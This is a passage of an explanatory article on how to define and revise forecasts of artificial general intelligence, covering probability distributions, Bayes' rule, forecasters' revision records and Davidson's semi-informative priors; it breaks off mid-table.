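# How to revise forecasts of artificial general intelligence and its risks as AI advances

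## What is being forecast, and where AI stands at the end of 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Nobody has built it yet, but people have been predicting when it will arrive, and revising their predictions, for decades. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected it in 2010, and by 1999 he expected it in 2040, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes its own and earlier methods. By contrast, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of recent forecasts with events and found that nearly everyone, including AI researchers, had expected slower progress.

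How much such a surprise should change a forecast depends on what was forecast, and "when will we get AGI?" can mean several things.

### Four questions under one name

People who argue about AGI may be arguing about whether machines can reach that level at all (feasibility), when the first one will (timing), how fast the technology will then spread into everyday use (diffusion), or how much damage it may do (harm). Answering one of these questions tells us little about the others.

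Timing and diffusion cause the most confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, distinguishes three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when widely used products include it; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists typically forecast the first and economists the last. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

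A new technology can take decades to have large effects. American manufacturing saw broad productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch. But opening an account is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory or a firm around a new technology, so that figure is weak evidence about how soon larger effects will come.

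Harm is even less closely tied to the date. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a system well short of AGI could be dangerous in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion. Someone else might expect AGI in three years and think it will go well. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) separated the two questions by asking researchers to assume that human-level machines would exist at some point, and then asking how good or bad the result would be for humanity. Moving a date ten years closer leaves less time to prepare, which is a reason for more worry, but how much more needs a separate argument.

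### The definitions in use

Even a forecast only of when AGI will arrive has to define AGI, and forecasters have used several definitions. OpenAI's charter defines it by "most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". The most often quoted forecasts use more exact wording.

Two of the thresholds come from the AI Impacts survey, reported in full in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Some of its 2,778 respondents answered questions about "high-level machine intelligence" and others about "full automation of labor". Another threshold comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments). The panel's latest AGI dates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's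 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The AI Futures Project mostly forecasts narrower milestones on the way to AGI, because it expects AI to speed up AI research before AI can do everything else.

| Threshold | Who uses it | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Grace and colleagues | Accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers |
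| Full automation of labor | Grace and colleagues | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, if someone built the machines |
| AGI (LEAP) | Forecasting Research Institute | As a commercial product, outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor |
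| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | Replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | Automate all AI research and development, including the choice and interpretation of experiments |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The two survey definitions include physical work, so a machine that could run a law firm but couldn't wire a house wouldn't meet them, though it could meet LEAP's definition or qualify as TED-AI. LEAP's AGI can cost five times as much as a person, while high-level machine intelligence has to be cheaper than one. But LEAP requires a product on the market, whereas the survey respondents were told, "Think feasibility, not adoption".

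LEAP's panelists forecast the year in which more than half of them will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it is first built. A footnote to the published results describes the target differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile. The term "high-level machine intelligence" has also had more than one meaning. Sarma and colleagues list an older definition that requires machines only to do most professions as well as a typical human.

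The survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 but of full automation of labor only by 2116. Yet by definition, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can automate every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. They suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks, or may have read "automation" as actual adoption despite the instruction not to. The group asked about labor had also just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. If any of these explanations is right, some of the 69-year gap reflects how people read the question rather than the pace of AI.

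Company forecasts are often vaguer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, predicted in March 2025 that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this testable. It took the prediction to imply AI that can virtually fully automate AI research, most remote scientific research and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, and proposed to call the prediction false if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027. Anthropic's wording left the probability unclear, since "we expect" suggests more than 50% and some of the company's other phrases suggest less. The post guessed that Anthropic meant about 50%, against the post's own estimate of about 6%.

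### One person, several dates

Each of the AI Futures Project's milestones requires the one before it. An AI that automates all AI research must be able to do the coding, and one that matches top experts at virtually everything must be able to do AI research. A forecast that dates all the milestones should therefore put Automated Coder first and TED-AI last, with a gap that depends on how quickly AI gains the other skills after coding.

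In January 2026, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave even odds of an Automated Coder by mid-2032 and of TED-AI by the start of 2035. A reader who saw only one of those dates could read it correctly and still be two and a half years off about his views on AGI. He and his colleagues have since moved their dates much earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, but their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

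Which of two forecasters has the shorter AGI timeline can even depend on which milestone counts as AGI. A commenter on the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported a shorter timeline than Lifland's for the Automated Coder but a longer one for TED-AI.

### A timeline is a spread of dates

A timeline, in this field, is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. Take an invented forecaster who, at the end of 2026, divides 100 percentage points like this:

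| AGI arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 12% | 37% |
| 2030 | 8% | 45% |
| 2031 | 7% | 52% |
| 2032–2040 | 23% | 75% |
| 2041–2070 | 15% | 90% |
| Later, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the most likely year, here 2028. The median is the year in which the running total of probability passes 50%, here 2031. The tail is the long run of late years that each have a low probability. This forecaster can call 2028 the most likely year for AGI and still think there is a 75% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2028.

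The tail also determines how far the forecast shifts when time passes without AGI. Suppose 2028 ends without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. The first 25 points are gone, and the median of the remaining 75 falls in 2036, if the points for 2032 to 2040 are spread evenly. Two years without AGI have moved the median five years later. The forecaster may well also be less sure of the date than before. The AI Futures Project made the same point in reply to a reader, saying that when timelines lengthen, the uncertainty can spread over more years of the right tail.

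Real forecasts have this lopsided shape. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives each forecaster's distribution for when the Automated Coder will arrive. All three reached a 10% probability in the first half of 2027. Their medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Their 90% dates were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. So they agreed that it could happen very soon, and disagreed mainly about how long it might take if it didn't.

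Newspapers have confused the mode of a forecast with its median. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That year was close to their mode, but their medians for AGI, in the sense of TED-AI, were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's median and reported the difference as a change of mind. Some also wrote, incorrectly, that the group had been confident of 2027. Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035. These shifts were between two and four years, and the rest of the reported change was the difference between a mode and a median.

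Overlooking the conditions attached to a forecast leads to a similar mistake. LEAP's median expert put AGI in 2050 if it arrives before 2100, and gave that condition an 80% chance. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it would not reach 50% until the later 2050s. Lifland and colleagues' August forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slowed it down, a late arrival would not by itself show that those forecasts were wrong.

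### AI in December 2026

The "rapid progress" behind these revisions is easiest to see in software. The best systems, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI completes at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the record at 80% success was an hour and a half on April 20, 2026. Less than three weeks later, METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But failing one task in five is still too often for a lot of unsupervised work. Abilities are also uneven. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 test based on the psychology of human intelligence, on which GPT-5, then a leading model, scored 57% of the level of a well-educated adult,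 with long-term memory among its worst gaps. It is also hard to tell how much AI speeds up real work. In figures that Lifland and colleagues collected, Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made their coding about four times as fast, while a METR study found a speedup of between 4% and 20%. METR thinks its numbers are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

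## How much a piece of evidence should move a forecast

According to METR's measurements, the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success doubled in under three weeks in the spring of 2026. Whether that is a reason to expect AGI sooner depends on how likely such a jump was if AGI is close and how likely it was if AGI is far off. Bayes' rule combines those two probabilities with the old forecast to produce the new one.

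### Bayes' rule in odds

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. In terms of odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the forecast before the observation and the posterior is the forecast after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

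Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks a fast trend in AI capabilities over the coming year is 60% likely if AGI will arrive by 2030 and 30% likely if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2. If the fast trend appears, her odds double to 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%.

A forecaster can picture 100 possible futures. AGI arrives by 2030 in 20 of them, and 12 of those 20 have the fast trend. The fast trend also appears in 24 of the other 80, so 36 futures have it, and AGI arrives by 2030 in a third of those. The other 64 futures lack the fast trend, and AGI arrives by 2030 in 8 of them, or 12.5%. So a forecaster who would go up to 33% after a fast year has to come down to 12.5% after a slow one.

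Before the year begins, there is a 36% chance that her probability will be 33.3% at the end of it and a 64% chance that it will be 12.5%. The average is (0.36 × 33.3%) + (0.64 × 12.5%) = 12% + 8% = 20%, which is her starting probability. For any hypothesis and any observation, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is.

### What the forecast should already include

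Impressive progress is almost no evidence that AGI is coming soon if it was nearly as likely otherwise. If a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and thinks fast progress is 90% likely with AGI on the way by then and 80% likely without it, seeing fast progress should raise her forecast only to 22%. Not seeing it should lower her forecast to 11%. If she thought fast progress was equally likely either way, seeing it should not change her forecast, however good the new systems are.

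On METR's trend, the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, called this impressive in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). But he had expected it, so it didn't shorten his AGI timeline.

The same result can be evidence for one person and not for another. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. A year of disappointing scores should lengthen the timelines of those who expected it early. But someone may expect a long wait because they think benchmarks measure little of what matters, and for that person the likelihood ratio is close to 1 whatever the scores are.

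Today's forecast should also reflect evidence that the forecaster expects to see. If she is 90% sure that a much stronger model will come out next year, and knows that seeing it would move her forecast to 33%, her forecast should already be 30% or more.

A person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, which limits how often a small probability can grow into a large one. Suppose someone puts AGI by 2030 at 1% and thinks there is a chance *q* that they will ever reach 10%. Imagine that they stop updating if they reach 10%. Even if they dropped to zero in every other case, their average future probability would be *q* × 10%. That can't be more than 1%, so *q* can't be more than 10%. In general, nobody should think it more than 1/*x* likely that their probability will ever grow *x*-fold. The same limit applies to the probability that AGI won't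 arrive by 2030, so someone who is 99% sure that it will should think it at most 10% likely that they will ever fall to 90%.

### When a change of mind is predictable

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote *Predictable updating about AI risk* in 2023 because he kept seeing people try a better model and become much more worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. That makes sense for those who hadn't expected AI to improve so fast. But Carlsmith thought that many people, himself included, had expected this progress and were worried only once they saw it.

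He illustrates the mistake with GPT-6, then a distant prospect. Suppose you are 80% sure that it will be "scary smart", and you would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your estimate today should be (0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 10%), or 42%. But it is hard to fear a system that doesn't exist yet, so you might guess that you would be at only 20% after seeing a scary smart GPT-6, which gives 18% today. You would then agree that, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, you will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because you expect the ticket to be worth $20 in that case. If GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, you will be at 50% and will have to sell a ticket worth $50 for $30.

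In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built. He later realised that if it did exist, he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk would justify, so his 5% had been too low when he wrote it.

Carlsmith shows that a rational forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of her next revision. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in the newspaper, has a 99% chance of going up to 100% and a 1% chance of falling to zero. Her confidence will probably rise, but the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 99%.

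He argues that in most cases people should expect to move towards what they already believe. Someone who thinks AI is probably not dangerous should expect to become more sure of this as reassuring evidence comes in. If they keep getting more worried instead, they have probably been giving the arguments for danger too little weight.

There are exceptions, and Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, with a good example. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so. You will probably pass that spot without seeing a sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. So you can expect to become more worried about something you rightly think won't happen.

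Someone who thinks AGI is likely, but catastrophe unlikely even with AGI, can expect to worry more as AGI gets closer and less once it has arrived safely. This works only if they can't find out beforehand how dangerous AGI will be, and the increase has to be small. They could raise their probability of catastrophe from 8% to 10%, but raising it to 50% because there was no sign of danger would be inconsistent with their earlier view.

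The argument also assumes that your future self will judge better than you do now, which isn't always true. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will seem likely once they are on board but shouldn't raise their estimate today. Carlsmith trusts his own future judgement about AI more than he trusts that person's judgement on the plane, because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call.

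Carlsmith also warns against using the rule to defend an old estimate. Under the 1/*x* limit, someone who puts the probability at one in five million should be almost certain that their estimate will never reach 20%. If they later see evidence that makes 20% seem right, the most likely explanation is that they never thought carefully about the original estimate. They should admit the mistake and move straight to 20%. Carlsmith more than doubled his own 5% estimate soon after publishing it, and says that he was probably just wrong.

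### Common faults

**Counting the same evidence twice.** A forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only if each one takes into account the evidence she has already counted. Three unrelated observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would take her from 20% to 67%. If all three have the same cause, so that the first makes the other two certain, she should move only to 33%.

Wiblin listed five developments in 2026 that made AGI seem closer to him, including useful AI agents, fast-growing revenue at AI companies and Anthropic's report that AI was speeding up its research. These three overlap a good deal, since customers pay for the agents because they are useful, and Anthropic's researchers use them too. He shortened his timeline by only about a year in total, so he probably wasn't counting each development in full.

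Agreement between methods raises the same problem. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive: from METR's time horizons, from AI companies' revenue, and from how much AI speeds up programmers. The estimates were close, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs to all three calculations, and the group conceded that it might have unconsciously favoured values that fitted its existing views. The agreement is still evidence, but weaker than if the three estimates were independent.

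Forecasters also learn from each other. In 2024, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2038 to 2035, partly, he thinks, because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. When several members of one circle revise their dates around the same time, an outsider shouldn't treat each revision as independent evidence.

People can overreact to a vivid experience with a new AI system. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying new ones, he compared them to a "powerful alien tool". Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had been rising at a roughly steady rate since late 2024. Karpathy's reaction is defensible, because a steady fall in errors can suddenly make an agent worth using, once handing over a task takes less time than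 doing it. But that change is much stronger evidence about usefulness than about the pace of progress.

If a fast year would have shortened a forecaster's timeline, a slower one should lengthen it, even if there is no particular event to react to. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) is a good example. Progress had sped up, with the length of tasks that AI could complete doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But he had thought it quite possible that AI would be handling eight-hour tasks by August, and it wasn't. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, meaning he treated such a year as roughly half as likely if automation was coming by then as if it wasn't. He lowered his probability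 for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. Steady progress had also made an early plateau less likely, which partly offset the effect of slower progress than he had thought possible.

People move the goalposts when they decide what an observation means only after seeing it. A sceptic can respond to each new achievement by saying that it never required real intelligence. On the other side, Carlsmith recalls someone who would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort", so no observation could reassure him.

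The remedy is to write down beforehand what each hypothesis predicts. When Redwood Research set out its test of Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, it also described what it expected by then if the prediction failed. It thought AI might make research engineering inside the leading companies about twice as fast, and would succeed more than half the time at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. Anyone who shares that view can't later count those achievements as strong evidence that Anthropic was right.

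### How forecasters' dates have moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have unusually complete forecasting records. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) covers them up to January 2026. The April 2026 row is based on the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
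|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (in December) | 2050 (in July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Many others moved in the same directions. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, collected repeated forecasts from people whose track records it respects. Most of them shortened their AGI timelines in 2023 and 2024, and several lengthened them during 2025. All those who revised between January and April 2026 shortened them again. The definitions of AGI in the collection match only loosely, so the directions of the revisions are more reliable than their sizes. Wiblin describes a similar swing in general opinion in *What the hell happened with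 AGI timelines in 2025?* Timelines shortened after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, but by late 2025 they were longer than before those releases.

The revisions were only partly responses to new evidence about AI. In July 2022, Lifland moved his forecast ten years earlier because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. In 2025, he moved it from 2031 to 2033 after the group corrected errors in its forecasting model and after signs that AI tools could slow programmers down. He then moved it to 2035 because of early results from a new forecasting model. Much of that four-year delay came from better calculations rather than news about AI. Bayes' rule doesn't account for this kind of revision, because it assumes that forecasters have already worked out everything their evidence implies.

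In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons, and both men shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete at 80% success, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Opus 4.6 was also one of the new data points on the trend, so it affected both his estimate of the speed of progress and his estimate of how much progress was still needed. Both changes could be right, since time horizons leave out a lot of what makes a model useful, but using the same model to support both makes it easy to count evidence twice.

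By August the medians had moved earlier by about another half a year, and the group described its timelines as only slightly shorter. A larger move followed in November. In August the group also agreed that all its forecasters would assume nobody would deliberately slow AI down. Some had already been assuming this, while the group's published notes implied the opposite. Changing an assumption like this can shift a forecast date even if the forecaster's views about AI stay the same.

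### Overreaction or mixed evidence?

Some readers took these swings as a bad sign. One wrote to the AI Futures Project that a delay from 2027 to 2031 was so drastic that they now trusted the group less. Another thought the same change was intellectually honest, and Kokotajlo replied that his own shift was more like 2027 to 2029.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test for whether someone changes their mind too much. It is based on the idea that revising a belief should, on average, bring a person closer to certainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p*, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the worked example above, both are 0.01. Uncertainty is zero once the answer is known, so a forecaster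 who starts at 20% should expect total movement of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, by then. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% too much movement on average.

Greenblatt's forecasts suit this test because he gave probabilities for one event with a fixed deadline. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to about 26%, almost exactly his estimate at the start of 2025. He gave little weight to the first models that beat his expectations, since some variation is normal, but the next ones beat them too. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take a person months, when it could easily check its own work.

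The squares of his two changes add up to 0.022, while someone who starts at 25% should expect a total of 0.19 by the time the answer is known. He has moved without becoming any more certain. Overreaction produces this pattern, but two changes of about ten points are far too few to show that he overreacted. The second change implies a likelihood ratio of about 2, which is modest for the evidence he describes. He says that his guesses are unstable and that another week of thought had moved him moderately towards longer timelines, so a few points of any such revision may be noise.

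The medians in the table are harder to judge. Augenblick and Rabin prove that their test can't work on a person's changing estimate of an open-ended quantity, such as next quarter's inflation, unless one also knows how uncertain the person was. Median dates also exaggerate small changes. If the invented forecaster from the first section moved just 5 of her 100 points from the years before 2031 to the years after 2040, her median would jump from 2031 to 2033. It would be easier to tell overreaction from a fair response if forecasters regularly published their probability of AGI by the same few dates.

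Psychological research suggests that people may revise their forecasts too much or too little. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. The participants overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, switching at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The curve that best fits their answers implies that people treat a ratio of 1.1 as about 1.16 and a ratio of 10 as about 5. They also gave too little weight to the number of signals. Beliefs implied by S&P 500 option prices moved too much when the outcome was months away, and either too little or about the right amount in the last two weeks. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, describe a related bias in which people give their earlier beliefs too little weight and so follow the latest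 signals.

AGI forecasters receive a stream of mostly weak signals about an event that may be years away. If they resemble the people in these studies, they will revise too much after each new model but too little over a long series of them. They may well differ, since they think about the question for a living, but Lifland's record looks a bit like this. Between 2021 and April 2025 he revised his median for AGI five times, each time to an earlier date. This suggests each revision was too small, especially since a median tends to drift later when nothing happens. It also fits Todd's finding that nearly everyone expected too little.

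From 2025 the pattern changed, and Lifland's forecast moved later and then back. In April 2025 his median for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. In January 2026 his median for the Automated Coder was early 2032, and by August it was January 2030. Although he ended up with nearly the same date after 16 months of news and model corrections, the swing is not good evidence that he overreacted, because nobody has shown that the reversal was predictable at the time. The swing was also small compared with his stated uncertainty, since his 10% and 90% dates in August were more than 40 years apart.

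## Base rates: forecasting from how often such things have happened

Bayes' rule revises an existing forecast, so a forecaster needs a first forecast to revise. One starting point is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in past cases that seem similar. Forecasters call those cases the reference class.

### The outside view

A couple who want to know how long their new kitchen will take can list the jobs, estimate each one and add up the times. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this the inside view. The couple can also take the outside view and ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. The neighbours' times include delays that nobody planned for, so they may well be the better guide.

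Tom Davidson took an outside view of AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability of AGI by a given year would be reasonable for someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year usually given for the start of AI research. Each year this person hears how much effort went into AI and whether AGI exists, but nothing about what AI can do.

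### From sunrises to AGI

Davidson starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for sunrises. If all you know is that the sun has risen on each of *N* days, the rule puts the chance of a sunrise tomorrow at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). The formula adds two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

For AGI, each year of research counts as a trial, and so far every trial has failed. After *n* failures, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next year succeeds. At the end of 2020, after 64 failures, the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

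But the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, and ambitious research rarely succeeds that quickly. The answer also depends on how long a trial is. With one-month trials, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%, and with two-year trials it drops to 83%.

The problem is Laplace's assumption that every value of the underlying chance is equally likely at the outset. Many processes rarely succeed. Yet, as *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out, the assumption makes a chance between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457.

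### The generalized rule

Davidson replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability, *f*, which expresses how hard AGI seemed before anyone had tried to build it. He also lets the number of imaginary successes vary. He calls these virtual successes, and with *v* of them the rule becomes:

chance of success in the next trial = 1/(1/*f* + *n*/*v*)

The formula above comes from imagining *v* successes in *v*/*f* trials, a success rate of *f*. Adding *n* real failures brings the total to *v*/*f* + *n* trials, and dividing *v* by that total gives the formula.

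The more virtual successes a forecaster assumes, the more slowly failures lower the forecast. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example that starts with a chance of 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. Ten would suit someone already confident about how hard the problem is. Davidson thinks a number between 0.5 and 1 is reasonable for AGI and mostly uses 1, which simplifies the formula to 1/(1/*f* + *n*).

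The length of a trial no longer matters much, because *f* can change with it. A forecaster who thinks AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years can choose a yearly or a monthly *f* to match.

His preferred value of *f* for a calendar year is 1/300. From the end of 1956 to the end of 2026 there were 70 failed trials, so the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/(300 + 70), or about 0.27%. For the next ten years, multiply the chances of failure:

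369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

That is a 97.4% chance of no AGI by the end of 2036, and a 2.6% chance that it arrives.

For someone who started with a yearly chance of 1 in 300, seventy years of failure have lowered it only to 1 in 370. That person would have given an 81% chance of getting this far without AGI, so its absence is weak evidence. In this framework, the long history of failed attempts is therefore only a weak reason to think AGI is far off, though people often cite it. A forecast of 1% by 2036 has to come mainly from a very low *f*, meaning a belief in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries. With one virtual success, the median wait is 1/*f* − 1 trials, which is 299 years for an *f* of 1/300 and 999 years for 1/1000.

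The calendar-year version uses only one fact about AI each year, that AGI still doesn't exist. AI improved enormously between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026, but the formula's chance of AGI by the end of 2036 fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, mostly because six of the 16 remaining years had passed. If 2027 ends without AGI, the yearly chance will fall from 1 in 370 to 1 in 371, whether AI advances a great deal that year or not at all.

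### Counting effort instead of years

A year when the field doubles in size should probably count for more than a year when it doesn't grow, so Davidson also defines trials by the growth of research effort. The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4% a year between 1930 and 2014, and he counts each 4% increase in total AI research as one trial. An increase from 100 to 200 years of researchers' work counts as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000, because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of research that AGI requires.

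The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, which translates to roughly two and a half trials a year. That pace gives 175 trials through the end of 2026 and 25 more over the following ten years. With *f* still at 1/300, the chance of AGI in those ten years is 5%, about twice the calendar-year figure. If faster growth doubled the number of trials a year from now on, the chance would be 9.5%.

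To define a trial by computing power, he has to estimate how much computing power is equivalent to a given amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition benchmark 44-fold in seven years. The computation needed therefore halved about five and a half times while total research effort roughly doubled. From this, he treats 1% more research as equivalent to about 5% more computing power, so a trial is a 20% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system to date. That amount had been growing much faster than 20% a year. For 2036, he considered spending of $100 million and of $100 billion on the largest training run. AI companies have already spent more than the lower figure.

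He also tried basing *f* on biology. One version assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in its first 30 years, which he puts at about 10²⁴ operations. Another assumes an even chance only once a run uses as much as nervous systems have used over the whole of evolution, about 10⁴¹. The evolution version gives the higher chance of AGI by 2036, about 17% compared with 12%, even though it sets the even chance at far more computation. Its trials start only once a training run uses as much computation as a brain does in two weeks, so it included very few failures by 2020.

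Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter summary of the work, gives these chances of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from the end of 2020:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The central combined estimate begins with 30% weight on each kind of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. Bayes' rule then shifts weight away from any version of the estimate that made AGI likely by 2020. For example, someone who in 1956 gave equal weight to an *f* of 1/100 and an *f* of 1/1000 should have changed those weights to 39% and 61% by 2020.

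Davidson also calculated that his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI, as it did.

Defining trials by effort makes the forecast respond to an investment boom, provided the boom is likely to continue, but not to the results of that investment. Two training runs of the same size have the same effect on the formula, even if one produces a breakthrough and the other a disappointing model.

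### Which past cases count?

Everything so far depends on *f*, which in turn depends on what AGI is compared to. Any event belongs to many classes with different base rates, which is known as the reference-class problem. Davidson used four classes, and the last column of the table below applies his formula to each, with yearly trials, one virtual success and 70 failures.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
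|---|---|---|
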